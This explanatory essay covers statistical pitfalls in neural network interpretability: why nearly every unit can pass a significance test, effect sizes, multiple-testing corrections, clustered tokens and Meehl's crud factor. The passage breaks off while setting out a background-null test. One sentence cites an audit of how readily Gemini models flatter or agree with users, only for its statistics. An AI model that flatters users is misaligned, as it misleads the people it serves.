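# When nearly every unit responds: interpreting widespread selectivity in neural network probes

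## What does it mean for a unit to respond to a contrast?

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a trained neural network works by measuring the activity inside it. In a common experiment, borrowed from brain imaging, they feed the network two sets of inputs that differ in some property and record which internal components respond differently. Often, most of them do. This can look like strong evidence that the network represents the property, or like a sign that the measurement detects almost any difference.

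Suppose a researcher gives a language model 1,000 true statements and 1,000 false ones, and records the activity of all N = 4,096 neurons in one middle layer. For each neuron, the researcher tests whether average activity differs between the true and the false statements. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, 90% of the neurons differ, or about 3,686 of them. The researcher also believes that the model represents truth along one specific axis in the space of possible activity. A sceptic objects that the representation can't be specific if nearly every neuron responds.

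A real study found a proportion close to the invented one. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 5,120 neurons in one layer of the model Qwen 3.5 27B. They correlated each neuron's activity with estimates of two kinds of difficulty across 1,040 planning problems. After correction for the number of tests, 2,643 neurons correlated mainly with the difficulty of reasoning about single actions and their effects, and 2,317 mainly with the difficulty of working out which goals are reachable, which together make up 97% of the layer. Correlations with a graded score are only loosely comparable to a true/false comparison, but they raise the same puzzle.

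Many researchers keep only the units that respond most strongly, so it is easy to overlook what share of units respond at all. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), for instance, selects the units that pass a corrected threshold of 0.05, but keeps only the top 1% if more than 1% of all units pass.

### What the researcher measures

A neuron's activity is a single number. The neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with incoming values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.666. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this neuron's activity is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of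 about −3.02, so its activity is zero.

Researchers use the word "neuron" loosely, though. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Many studies treat each coordinate of that vector as a unit. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) count 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units this way in LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 blocks of layers. The difference matters, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, because neurons in the strict sense pass through the non-linear function one at a time, which makes each more likely to mean something by itself. The coordinates of the residual stream don't pass through it this way, and there is no particular reason for meaningful features to line up with them.

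An attention head, which moves information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another, is harder to reduce to a number because its output is a vector. A researcher can measure the vector's length, its position along a chosen direction, or how much attention the head gives a certain token. A researcher can also swap the head's output between two prompts and measure how much the model's answer changes. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used this kind of causal analysis, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They found a population of mid-layer heads that track whether a representation, such as a person's belief, differs from reality.

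A unit can also be a latent, one of the parts from which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a layer's activity. The SAE is a second network that learns to do this with only a few parts active at a time. A typical latent is at zero on most tokens, so a higher average for true statements can mean that it switches on more often for them, or equally often but more strongly.

Every unit also has a separate value at every token of a statement, so the researcher has to choose which tokens to use. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read activity at the closing punctuation mark. They did this after finding that swapping internal activity around the end of the statement, between a prompt with a true statement and one with a false statement, changed the model's leaning between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Researchers can also average over all tokens, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that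 an average over French text cannot separate a unit for French nouns from a unit for French verbs. Researchers must also decide whether to keep the sign of a unit's response. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) takes absolute values before testing, so a swing to −3 counts for as much as a swing to +3.

### Choosing the comparison

A contrast compares activity on two sets of inputs, and what it can isolate depends heavily on the comparison set. Suppose a researcher is looking for units that respond to politicians. Gurnee and colleagues note that if the comparison set is random words, a unit that responds to people in general will also respond to the contrast. So will a unit that responds to anything political if the comparison set is the names of other people.

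The usual remedy is to match the two sets on everything except the property of interest. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare 240 sentences of twelve words with 240 strings of twelve non-words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about false photographs. Like a belief, a photograph can misrepresent the present scene, but it involves no mind.

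True and false statements are hard to match. Marks and Tegmark generate theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", which keeps grammar and topic constant, but the true statements still tend to be more probable. Across the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns. When the same statements are negated, the correlation becomes −0.63, because "France" is the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Mixing plain and negated statements can therefore weaken the correlation between truth and probability, though truth may still correlate with other properties.

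### Significance and size

The standard tool for one neuron is Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the two average activities by the standard error, the typical amount by which such a difference would vary from sample to sample. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the underlying averages were equal. If no neuron in the layer distinguished true from false, about 5% of 4,096, or 205, would still pass the test at the 0.05 threshold. In the invented study 3,686 pass, so false alarms cannot explain most of them. But a small p-value is only evidence that a neuron's two averages are not exactly equal. It does not show that the difference is large, that truth causes it, or that the network uses it.

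Size needs its own measure. The standardised difference, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each set:

d = (average on true − average on false) / standard deviation

Suppose a neuron's activity averages 0.52 on true statements and 0.50 on false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both sets. The effect size is d = 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. With 1,000 statements in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.10 × √(2/1,000), or about 0.0045, so the t statistic is about 4.5. The p-value is below 0.00001, which is strong evidence that the means differ. But if both sets of activities follow bell curves, the curves share 92% of their area, and guessing "true" whenever the activity exceeds 0.51 would be right only 54% of the time.

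Some researchers would not call such a neuron selective. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, require that there be no overlap between a neuron's activity on members of a category and its activity on everything else. In their small networks, which sorted 500 artificial inputs into ten categories, usually no more than 10% of the neurons in the middle layer met that standard. The neuron with d = 0.2 falls far short of it. The 90% figure relies on a much weaker definition, under which a unit is selective if its activity differs at all between the two sides of the contrast.

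### Probes and axes

One neuron with d = 0.2 is close to useless for detecting truth, but a linear probe can use all 4,096 neurons together. It multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total exceeds a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on labelled statements and checks them on new ones.

The same procedure can be described geometrically. Each statement is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. The 4,096 weights define a direction, or axis, in that space, and the probe's total gives the statement's position along it, up to a scale factor. These positions have averages and a spread, so a researcher can compute a standardised difference for an axis just as for a neuron. A capital D denotes the standardised difference for an axis.

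The simplest axis is the mean-difference direction, the vector from the average activity on false statements to the average activity on true ones, which needs no fitting. Each entry is one neuron's difference in average activity, which is 0.02 for the neuron in the example. The 4,096 separate tests are therefore based on the same 4,096 differences that make up this direction. Marks and Tegmark favour it over the direction found by logistic regression, a common fitting method, because the fitted direction can tilt away from the truth axis when another feature's direction is not perpendicular to that axis. In their experiments, mean-difference probes generalised to new kinds of statement about as well as fitted ones, and moving activity along the mean-difference direction changed the model's answers more than moving it along fitted directions.

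In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way a network can develop a truth axis. They train a one-layer toy transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorises individual facts. Much later, it learns to separate true from false along a linear direction, which improves its predictions of later text. In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue for a more local encoding, in individual neurons that represent truthfulness whatever the subject.

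### Local and distributed codes

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if the network uses one computing element for each thing. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many things. Distributed codes range from sparse, where a small proportion of neurons is active for any one thing, to dense, where the whole population is involved every time.

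Four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), are enough to show the difference.

| Object | Local code | Sparse distributed code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 1 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 1 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 1 |
| Neurons whose average differs between red and blue | 4 | 2 | 3 |

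In the sparse code, the four neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square, and each object turns on two of them. Half is a large fraction for a sparse code, but only because the example is so small. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a sparse code might turn on 40. In the dense code, no neuron has a meaning by itself, and only the whole pattern identifies the object.

The codes differ greatly in capacity. According to Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019), in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, N neurons can represent at most N things in a local code, but up to M to the power N in a dense code whose neurons have M levels of activity. Four on/off neurons can therefore represent up to four things in a local code and sixteen in a dense one. The dense code's higher capacity comes with cross-talk, since every neuron is involved in representing everything. Olah (2023),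 in *Distributed Representations*, treats the dense code as an extreme case of superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has neurons.

In the bottom row of the table, all four neurons in the local code respond to the contrast between red and blue, even though none of them is a neuron for red. They respond because each fires for one object and every object has a colour. A local code can therefore produce a high count. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* distinguishes the two kinds of code by how many different stimuli a given neuron responds to, not by how many neurons respond to a given stimulus. Probes can cause the same confusion. Olah observes that a linear probe could read "red" from the local code, although it would be odd to say that the code has a "red" feature.

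### Four readings of the 90%

The invented result has at least four possible explanations, and more than one of them may hold at once.

The most mundane explanation is sample size. With 1,000 statements on each side, a Cohen's d of about 0.09 in either direction is enough for p < 0.05, and the share of significant neurons tends to rise with more statements. Much of the 90% might therefore reflect the number of statements used.

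The differences might also be real and fairly large but have little to do with truth. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the real but theoretically uninteresting associations that link almost all variables in a field. If neural networks have similar associations, sorting the same statements by an unrelated property, such as the number of letters, could also produce a count near 90%.

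The researcher thinks the model represents truth along one axis that isn't aligned with any single neuron, so moving along it slightly changes the activation of nearly every neuron. If so, the 3,686 significant results all reflect that axis, and the pattern of increases and decreases across the layer should stay much the same whether the statements are about cities or Spanish vocabulary.

Finally, the true and false statements may differ in many ways, with different neurons responding to different ones. Probability is an obvious candidate, given the correlation of 0.85 in the city statements. The same ambiguity is possible in the planning study by Huang and colleagues. Its problems come from eight tasks, and each difficulty score includes a component shared by the whole task, so a neuron that responded only to one task's wording could still correlate with difficulty. In attention heads, Sahin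 and colleagues found that the signal accompanying false beliefs also appeared with false photographs and in tasks without natural language, which suggests a general response to mismatch. If neurons are responding to different properties, the mean-difference direction still exists, because any 4,096 differences form a vector, but it is a sum of unrelated effects and should change with the kind of statement.

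## Why does the share of significant units rise with sample size?

A significance test compares a difference with the uncertainty in measuring it, and that uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. Take one neuron from the invented truth study. Let n be the number of statements on each side and s the standard deviation of the neuron's activity within each set. An average over n statements varies between samples with a variance of s²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/n and a standard error of s × √(2/n). By the definition of d, the true difference is d × s. Dividing it by the standard error cancels s:

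t ≈ d × √(n/2) + noise

The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about one. The neuron counts as significant at the 0.05 level if t falls outside ±1.96. If d is exactly zero, that happens 5% of the time at any sample size. If d is anything else, d × √(n/2) moves further from zero without limit as the researcher adds statements, and eventually the neuron is significant almost every time.

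Suppose all 4,096 neurons have a true d of 0.1, so small that guessing from any one of them would be right only 52% of the time.

| Statements per side (n) | Value around which t varies | Share of neurons significant | Smallest observed d that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 11% | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 61% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | practically all | 0.03 |

The network is the same in every row, but a paper based on 100 statements might conclude that a small minority of neurons respond to truth, while a paper based on 10,000 statements might conclude that all of them do.

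Real neurons would have different values of d. If the true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the shares become 11%, 42% and 78%, and reach 93% at n = 100,000. The share rises more slowly because some neurons have a d very close to zero, but it still approaches 100% unless some have a d of exactly zero. A few might, such as a ReLU neuron that stays off for every statement of either kind. For the rest, d would be exactly zero only if two averages of a continuous quantity matched to every decimal place, and Meehl's crud factor is a reason to expect differences well away from zero.

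Geneticists have seen this rise in real data. In *How many biological replicates are needed in an RNA-seq experiment*, Schurch, Schofield and colleagues (2016) measured the activity of 7,126 genes in normal yeast and a mutant strain, with more than 40 usable samples of each. Most of the eleven statistical tools they tried found 60–75% of all genes significantly different, after correction for the number of tests. With three samples of each strain, nine of the tools found only 20–40% of those significant genes. False positives don't explain the rise, because the better tools reported very few when the team compared two random groups of normal samples, where every positive is false. A brain-scanning study found an even higher share, with responses in over 95% of the brain.

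### What the corrections control

Testing 4,096 neurons at once is bound to produce some false positives, so researchers usually correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number. Here it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000012, which keeps the chance of any false positive in the layer below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank, r, at which the p-value is no greater than 0.05 × r/N. The units up to that rank count as significant. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, the average proportion of false positives among the units declared significant.

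In both cases, a false positive is a true null (a unit whose true difference is exactly zero) that is declared significant. Neither correction is designed to exclude true differences that are too small to matter. If a layer contains no true nulls, a researcher could declare all 4,096 neurons significant and have a false discovery rate of zero. More generally, *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) explains that the rate for independent tests is at most the chosen level multiplied by the proportion of true nulls. If 1% of neurons are true nulls, a nominal rate of 5% is therefore at most 0.05% in practice.

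The corrections can still reduce the number of significant neurons at a given sample size, because they set a stricter cut-off. With d = 0.1 for every neuron and n = 1,000, Benjamini–Hochberg cuts the share from 61% to about 50%, and Bonferroni cuts it to under 2%. But a larger sample brings the share back up. Bonferroni raises the cut-off for t from 1.96 to about 4.37, which a researcher can offset by collecting five times as many statements. At n = 10,000, 99.7% of the neurons pass the Bonferroni cut-off. When 90% of neurons are already significant at 0.05, Benjamini–Hochberg removes few of them, because its cut-off is near 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

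The 97% in the planning study by Huang and colleagues is the share of units that remained significant after correction. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) also found that nearly every unit was significant after correction. Mazaheri measured how much more attention each of 96 heads in the language model Qwen3.6-27B gave to a passage when the task depended on the passage's language. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 94 heads were significant, and Mazaheri called the correction "uninformative". Comparing the sizes of the shifts was more useful. The median head in the layer of interest shifted 1.9 times as much as the median head in three comparison layers.

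### Correlated units

The neurons in a layer all read the same inputs, so their activities are correlated. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or satisfy a particular condition of positive dependence. It can fail for correlated two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction, even when the data follow bell curves. Dobriban showed this in July 2026, with a proof found by GPT-5.6 Pro. Statisticians had believed the opposite for about twenty years. In the counterexample, 96% of the units are true nulls, and a shared hidden factor moves the real signals in the opposite direction to the nulls. At a nominal level of 1%, the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04%.

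That excess is small, but Lei proved in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) that the worst-case ratio of the actual false discovery rate to the nominal level grows without bound as the nominal level approaches zero. A stricter version of the procedure keeps the rate at or below the nominal level under any dependence. It divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 8.9 for 4,096 neurons, so 0.05 becomes 0.0056.

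The bigger concern for most researchers is that the false discovery rate is an average over many imagined repetitions, while they have one data set. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculates that with a typical correlation of 0.1 between units, the average proportion of false discoveries usually changes by about 1% of its nominal value. But the proportion in any single data set has a standard deviation of about 60% of that value, so a list with a nominal 5% of false discoveries could easily contain 2% or 8%. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, showed that this variation arises because correlated test statistics of the true nulls can be more or less spread out in one data set than theory predicts. A wider spread puts more of them past the cut-off.

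None of this has much effect on the false discovery rate of a layer with hardly any true nulls. If 1% of the 4,096 neurons are nulls, then even if all 41 passed the test, they would make up only about 1% of the 3,686 significant results.

Correlation matters more for how much evidence the count provides. With no real differences, the expected number of significant neurons is 205, whether or not they are correlated. But if all the neurons were perfectly correlated, all 4,096 would pass in one experiment out of 20, on average, and none would pass in the others. Neurons in real layers are less correlated than that, but 3,686 significant neurons still provide much less evidence than 3,686 independent confirmations would. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) points out that attention heads in the same layer share inputs, so treating each head as a separate piece of evidence inflates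 significance. Its main test therefore shuffles the labels of the heads within each layer.

For the truth study, a researcher could shuffle the labels "true" and "false" among the statements, recount the significant neurons, and repeat this a thousand times. Shuffling preserves the correlations between neurons because each statement keeps its full pattern of activity. If the statements are independent, the recounts show how often chance alone would produce a count near 3,686.

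### Counting tokens

The statements may not be independent, though, and tokens almost never are. Suppose a researcher has 500 texts on each side, each 100 tokens long, and treats them as 50,000 inputs per side. Tokens from one text share a topic and a style, so a neuron that is unusually active on one of them is likely to be active on the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, in which m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ the correlation between items in the same cluster:

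design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 50,000 tokens on each side are equivalent to about 50,000 / 20.8 = 2,400 independent ones. Longer texts would barely help, because a text with this correlation is equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 5 independent tokens, however long it is. That limits 500 texts to the equivalent of 2,500 independent tokens.

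Ignoring the clustering makes the standard error too small by a factor of √20.8, or about 4.6. For a neuron with no true difference, t then has a standard deviation of about 4.6 instead of 1. Across 4,096 such neurons, about 67% would be significant (t outside ±1.96), and about 34% would survive a Bonferroni correction.

Published work contains errors of this kind, though usually milder. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with users, analyses 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set was equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, and the reported confidence intervals were 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects had the same direction in an analysis by prompt.

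One solution is to make the cluster the unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions but based its statistics on the questions. In the token example, the simplest method is to average each neuron's activity over a text and run the test with n = 500. Another solution is to use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes as a sliding scale. The scale runs from perfectly correlated items within a cluster, where each cluster counts as one observation, to uncorrelated items, where the usual formula applies. Statements generated from templates need similar care, since fifty sentences about French cities may count as far fewer than fifty independent statements.

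### Mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin

The best-known demonstration of how dependence between observations can affect significance tests is a neuroscience paper, *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021). It used public recordings of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice that were watching visual stimuli. Meijer divided each recording into one-minute bins and correlated each neuron's firing rate with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at that time. 70.5% of the neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin, and 68.8% with the price of Ethereum. After Bonferroni correction, the figures were still 34.7% and 33.9%. With 500 randomly timed windows of 300 milliseconds, which are closer to the trials of an ordinary experiment, 60.1% of neurons correlated with Bitcoin.

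The cause is slow drift in both firing rates and prices over the recording, which makes neighbouring minutes nearly identical. Two unrelated series that each contain only a few slow swings often correlate by chance, and the standard test counts every minute as an independent observation. A series of random numbers, which has no drift, correlated with only 4.9% of the neurons. When Meijer filtered the slow trends out of the prices, the share of significant neurons fell sharply.

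Shuffling the prices still left 41.5% of neurons significant, because shuffling destroys the drift that causes the problem. Two other methods keep the drift. Comparing each neuron with prices from other dates left 5.6% significant, and sliding the price series along the recording left 4.2%, both close to the 5% expected by chance. Adding a false discovery rate correction to these methods removed almost all the rest.

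The same error may have affected research on the striatum, a region deep in the brain where neurons are claimed to encode how rewarding an animal expects each action to be. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, with no connection to the task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as encoding the value of an action, when just under 10% would be expected by chance. They then analyzed real recordings with a method that accounts for drift and detected no such neurons. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* acknowledges that slow fluctuations in both neural activity and action values make the correlation hard to establish, but argues that the representation is real.

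Within a long document, a language model's activity and properties of the text such as topic or mood both change slowly from token to token. A researcher who correlates them one token at a time could therefore make Meijer's mistake, even though a trained model with fixed weights doesn't drift between inputs as a recording electrode does. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recommends redrawing the experimental variable many times by the rule that generated it, and comparing the real result with the results from the redrawn versions. In a study of texts, that means reassigning labels to whole texts instead of to tokens.

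Meijer's 70% and the 61% from neurons with d = 0.1 are different kinds of result. Meijer's correlations are false positives, and a valid test reduces them to the chance rate. The d = 0.1 neurons do differ between true and false statements, so a valid test should keep finding them, and will find more of them with more data. Retesting on new inputs can distinguish the two. With 1,000 new statements on each side, a neuron with a true d of 0.1 would show a difference in the same direction as before 99% of the time, while a false positive would do so only half the time on average. Replication shows that a difference is real, but other comparisons, such as one with an untrained network, would be needed to show that truth causes it or that training produced it.

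### What to report instead of a count

A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the study, so *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) recommends reporting the effect itself and its plausible range. For a layer of neurons, that means reporting the whole distribution of d.

Effect sizes (d) should be measured on statements that were not used to choose the neurons, because selecting neurons for significance exaggerates their estimates. With 100 statements per side, a neuron needs an observed d of at least 0.28 to be significant. If the true value is 0.1, every neuron that reaches significance in the right direction has an estimate at least 2.8 times the true value.

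Held-out estimates are still noisy, and the noise adds about 2/n to the variance of the observed values, so a histogram of d is wider than the true distribution. At n = 100, 48% of neurons with no true difference would show a d beyond ±0.1. Subtracting 2/n from the observed variance gives a better estimate of the true spread. To get confidence intervals, the researcher can resample whole texts with replacement and recompute every neuron's d each time, which accounts for correlations both within texts and between neurons. Unlike the share of significant neurons, the estimated distribution stabilizes as n grows.

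If a paper needs a single number, the share of neurons whose effect size exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, such as |d| = 0.2, is more stable than the share below p = 0.05. In the yeast data, for example, three samples per strain were enough to find about 85% of the genes in the full data whose activity changed more than fourfold, and twenty were enough to find about 95%. Counts of small effects can also depend on arbitrary choices. Another of Mazaheri's experiments replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from randomly paired prompts. Four pairings gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42. Only 14 were significant every time, and most of the others were single heads with tiny effects.

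Some papers still present the number of significant units as their main result. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares passages of Herman Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with AI imitations and reports that 27,122 of 32,768 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or 83%, differ significantly. The paper puts the largest d at 1.4 in one place and 3.12 in another, so it is hard to judge how strongly the neurons respond. Melville's passages also overlap and come from a single story, so there are fewer independent observations than passages.

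The 90% in the invented study is just as ambiguous, because two layers with very different histograms of d could both produce it at n = 1,000. In one layer, every neuron might have a d of about 0.145 in one direction or the other, so no single neuron could classify statements as true or false with more than 53% accuracy. In the other, the values of d might follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.70. About 15% of the neurons would then have a d beyond ±1, and each of those could classify statements with at least 69% accuracy.

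## What is the crud factor, and does it apply to neural networks?

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist, thought that almost any two of people's traits are associated, whether or not a theory connects them, because the causes of those traits are interrelated. This widespread association is called the crud factor.

*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) gives the example of schoolchildren's colour-naming speed and their fathers' religious preference. No interesting theory links the two, but religion correlates with social class, and class affects how hard a child tries at anything resembling schoolwork. A father's occupation also correlates with his child's intelligence, which correlates with the child's vocabulary for colours. Two religious groups would have exactly the same average speed only if all these causes were balanced between them or the imbalances cancelled perfectly.

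*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) supports this with data from 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, who filled in a questionnaire about their families, plans and hobbies in 1966. Meehl and David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables and found a significant association in all 105 pairs. When they split hobbies and school clubs into separate yes-or-no variables, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92% were significant. For instance, students without siblings were nearly twice as likely to be Presbyterian as Baptist.

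Another of Meehl's examples resembles a layer of neurons even more closely. The MMPI, a personality questionnaire, asked people to mark 550 statements true or false. Among roughly 25,000 men and 25,000 women tested at the Mayo Clinic, the sexes differed significantly on 507 of the statements, again 92%. These included "I think Lincoln was greater than Washington" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough." The invented truth study has the same structure, with neurons in place of questionnaire items and truth in place of sex, and nearly the same percentage. Some of the items do concern things on which men and women differ a good deal, but you can't tell which ones from the count.

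Smaller samples produce fewer significant correlations. In 1991, Standing, Sproule and Khouzam examined 135 variables in 2,058 people and found that a variable correlated significantly with 41% of the others on average. This percentage could be lower than Meehl's because their sample was smaller, even if their data contained as much crud. A correlation has to reach about 0.043 to be significant with 2,058 people, but only about 0.008 with Meehl's 57,000. If the true correlations in the 1991 data followed a bell curve centered on zero, about 86% of them would have been significant in a sample of 57,000.

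Chance alone cannot produce so many associations this strong. *Everything Is Correlated*, an anthology of writings on the idea, includes a simulation of 1,000 independent variables, each with 1,000 observations. Only 0.2% of the correlations were stronger than 0.1 in either direction. The anthology also shows that the idea is older than Meehl. In 1938, the statistician Joseph Berkson observed that if a researcher already knows how a test will come out in a large sample, "it is no test at all".

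### Why false theories pass

Meehl objected to what psychologists inferred from their significant results. Most psychological theories predict only which of two groups will score higher. Meehl imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another at random, so that no theory has anything to do with the experiment that tests it. Since some difference almost always exists, and it can go only one of two ways, half of these irrelevant theories will predict the right direction. Small studies miss many of the differences, which keeps the success rate below half, but the rate gets closer to half as studies improve.

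In physics, better measurement makes a theory's test harder to pass, because the theory predicts a number and a more precise instrument allows less deviation from it. This contrast with physics is easy to overlook. *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, reports that its writer missed it on an earlier reading, although Meehl italicized it in his first paragraph.

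Meehl later estimated how often a worthless theory would succeed. If the average correlation between two variables in a field is 0.30, and a researcher splits people at the median of one variable, the two halves will differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on the other. With 37 people in each group, Meehl's rough figure for a typical study, a one-sided test in the correct direction would detect that difference 64% of the time. A theory with no truth in it would predict the correct direction half the time, so it would get significant support in about one study in three, while most researchers would expect one in twenty.

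The claim that many neurons respond to truth is even easier to support because it doesn't predict a direction for any neuron. A difference either way counts in its favour, so the chance of success in a large study approaches one instead of a half.

Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, applied the argument to a published finding. A psychologist had theorised that some psychiatric patients unconsciously believe that conception happens through the mouth, and that these patients would both see frogs in inkblots and have eating disorders. Of 31 patients who saw frogs, 19 had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who did not see frogs. Lykken asked 20 colleagues how probable the theory was, before and after they heard this highly significant result. The median answer was 1% both times. The colleagues accepted the association but found it easier to explain in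 other ways, for example that both symptoms are childish.

Lykken's remedy was to test several separate predictions of the same theory. A false theory with an even chance of passing each test has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four independent tests. But Lykken warned that predictions tested on the same sample are seldom independent, so the signs of 4,096 neurons in one experiment would not count as 4,096 successful predictions. He also recommended constructive replication, in which a second researcher is told only the claimed fact and devises new methods to check it. For the truth study, a second team would write its own true and false statements. More statements from the original templates would reproduce any imbalance in those templates along with the result.

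### How much crud is there?

Lykken thought of crud as the "ambient noise level" of a field, and suggested measuring it so that researchers could compare their findings with it. He guessed that the typical correlation in psychology was about 0.20, which corresponds to a d of about 0.4 for two groups of equal size. Meehl found correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 among the clinical scales of the MMPI, but conceded that nobody had accurate figures for the average in any field.

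The term has since become a common reason for ignoring small effects. Orben evaluated about 200 works on the crud factor and found that psychologists used the term in many different senses (*Travel Grant Report by Amy Orben*). The resulting review, *Crud (Re)Defined* by Orben and Lakens (2020), argues that this confusion has made crud a convenient excuse for dismissing unwanted results, when psychologists should treat it as a serious problem for their whole discipline.

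People often confuse crud with noise. For example, *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations between 0 and 0.20 are "nothing but noise", though it also notes Orben and Lakens' criticism. *The regression trap* quotes Orben and Lakens' own definition, which is that causal structures connect all the variables in correlational research and so produce real correlations between them. A correlation of 0.1 in a field with a background of 0.2 is therefore not an error, but we can't tell from its size whether it is crud or what a true theory would produce.

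Lykken's frog example shows that the size of a correlation can be misleading. Even with generous assumptions about how many patients hold the belief and how many of those develop symptoms, the theory implied a correlation of only about 0.20, no larger than Lykken's guess at the background correlation. The actual correlation was 0.46, too strong for the theory to explain.

A researcher who wants to call an effect crud therefore needs an estimate of the background correlations in that field. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a lower-bound estimate for psychology's 'crud factor'*, attempted one for aggression research. In two large samples, some correlations between aggression and variables with no sensible connection to it were as large as about 0.10. The method relies on the researchers' judgement of which connections are nonsensical, and the estimate covers only one outcome in two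 samples. It would be a poor guide to memory research, and there is no reason to expect the same value in a layer of a language model.

Measurement error is one reason the crud factor could differ in size between psychology and neural networks. Lykken suggested that psychologists often observe near-zero correlations because unreliable measurements hide associations between the underlying traits. A researcher can read an artificial neuron's activity almost exactly, so measurement error would hide little of any crud in a network.

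### Testing against a background instead of zero

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording has turned Lykken's suggestion into a test. The test, on his page *The Crud Factor*, compares a correlation with those typical of the field, rather than with zero as an ordinary test does.

For a contrast, the relevant correlation, r, is between a neuron's activity and the label "true" or "false". Let T be the total number of statements, or 2n. The calculation begins with Fisher's transformation, atanh(r), which hardly changes a small correlation (0.1 becomes 0.1003) but gives it a sampling variance of about 1/(T − 3) whatever its true value. The ordinary test divides by the square root of that variance:

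ordinary z = atanh(r) / √(1/(T − 3))

Kording then replaces the assumption that the true value is zero. Under the background null, the true value is a random draw from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the spread of transformed correlations between arbitrary pairs of variables in the field. An observed value then varies for two reasons, the spread of the background and the sampling noise, and their variances add up:

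adjusted z = atanh(r) / √(σ² + 1/(T − 3))

A neuron might have r = 0.1 in a field where σ is also 0.1. With equal numbers of true and false statements, that correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

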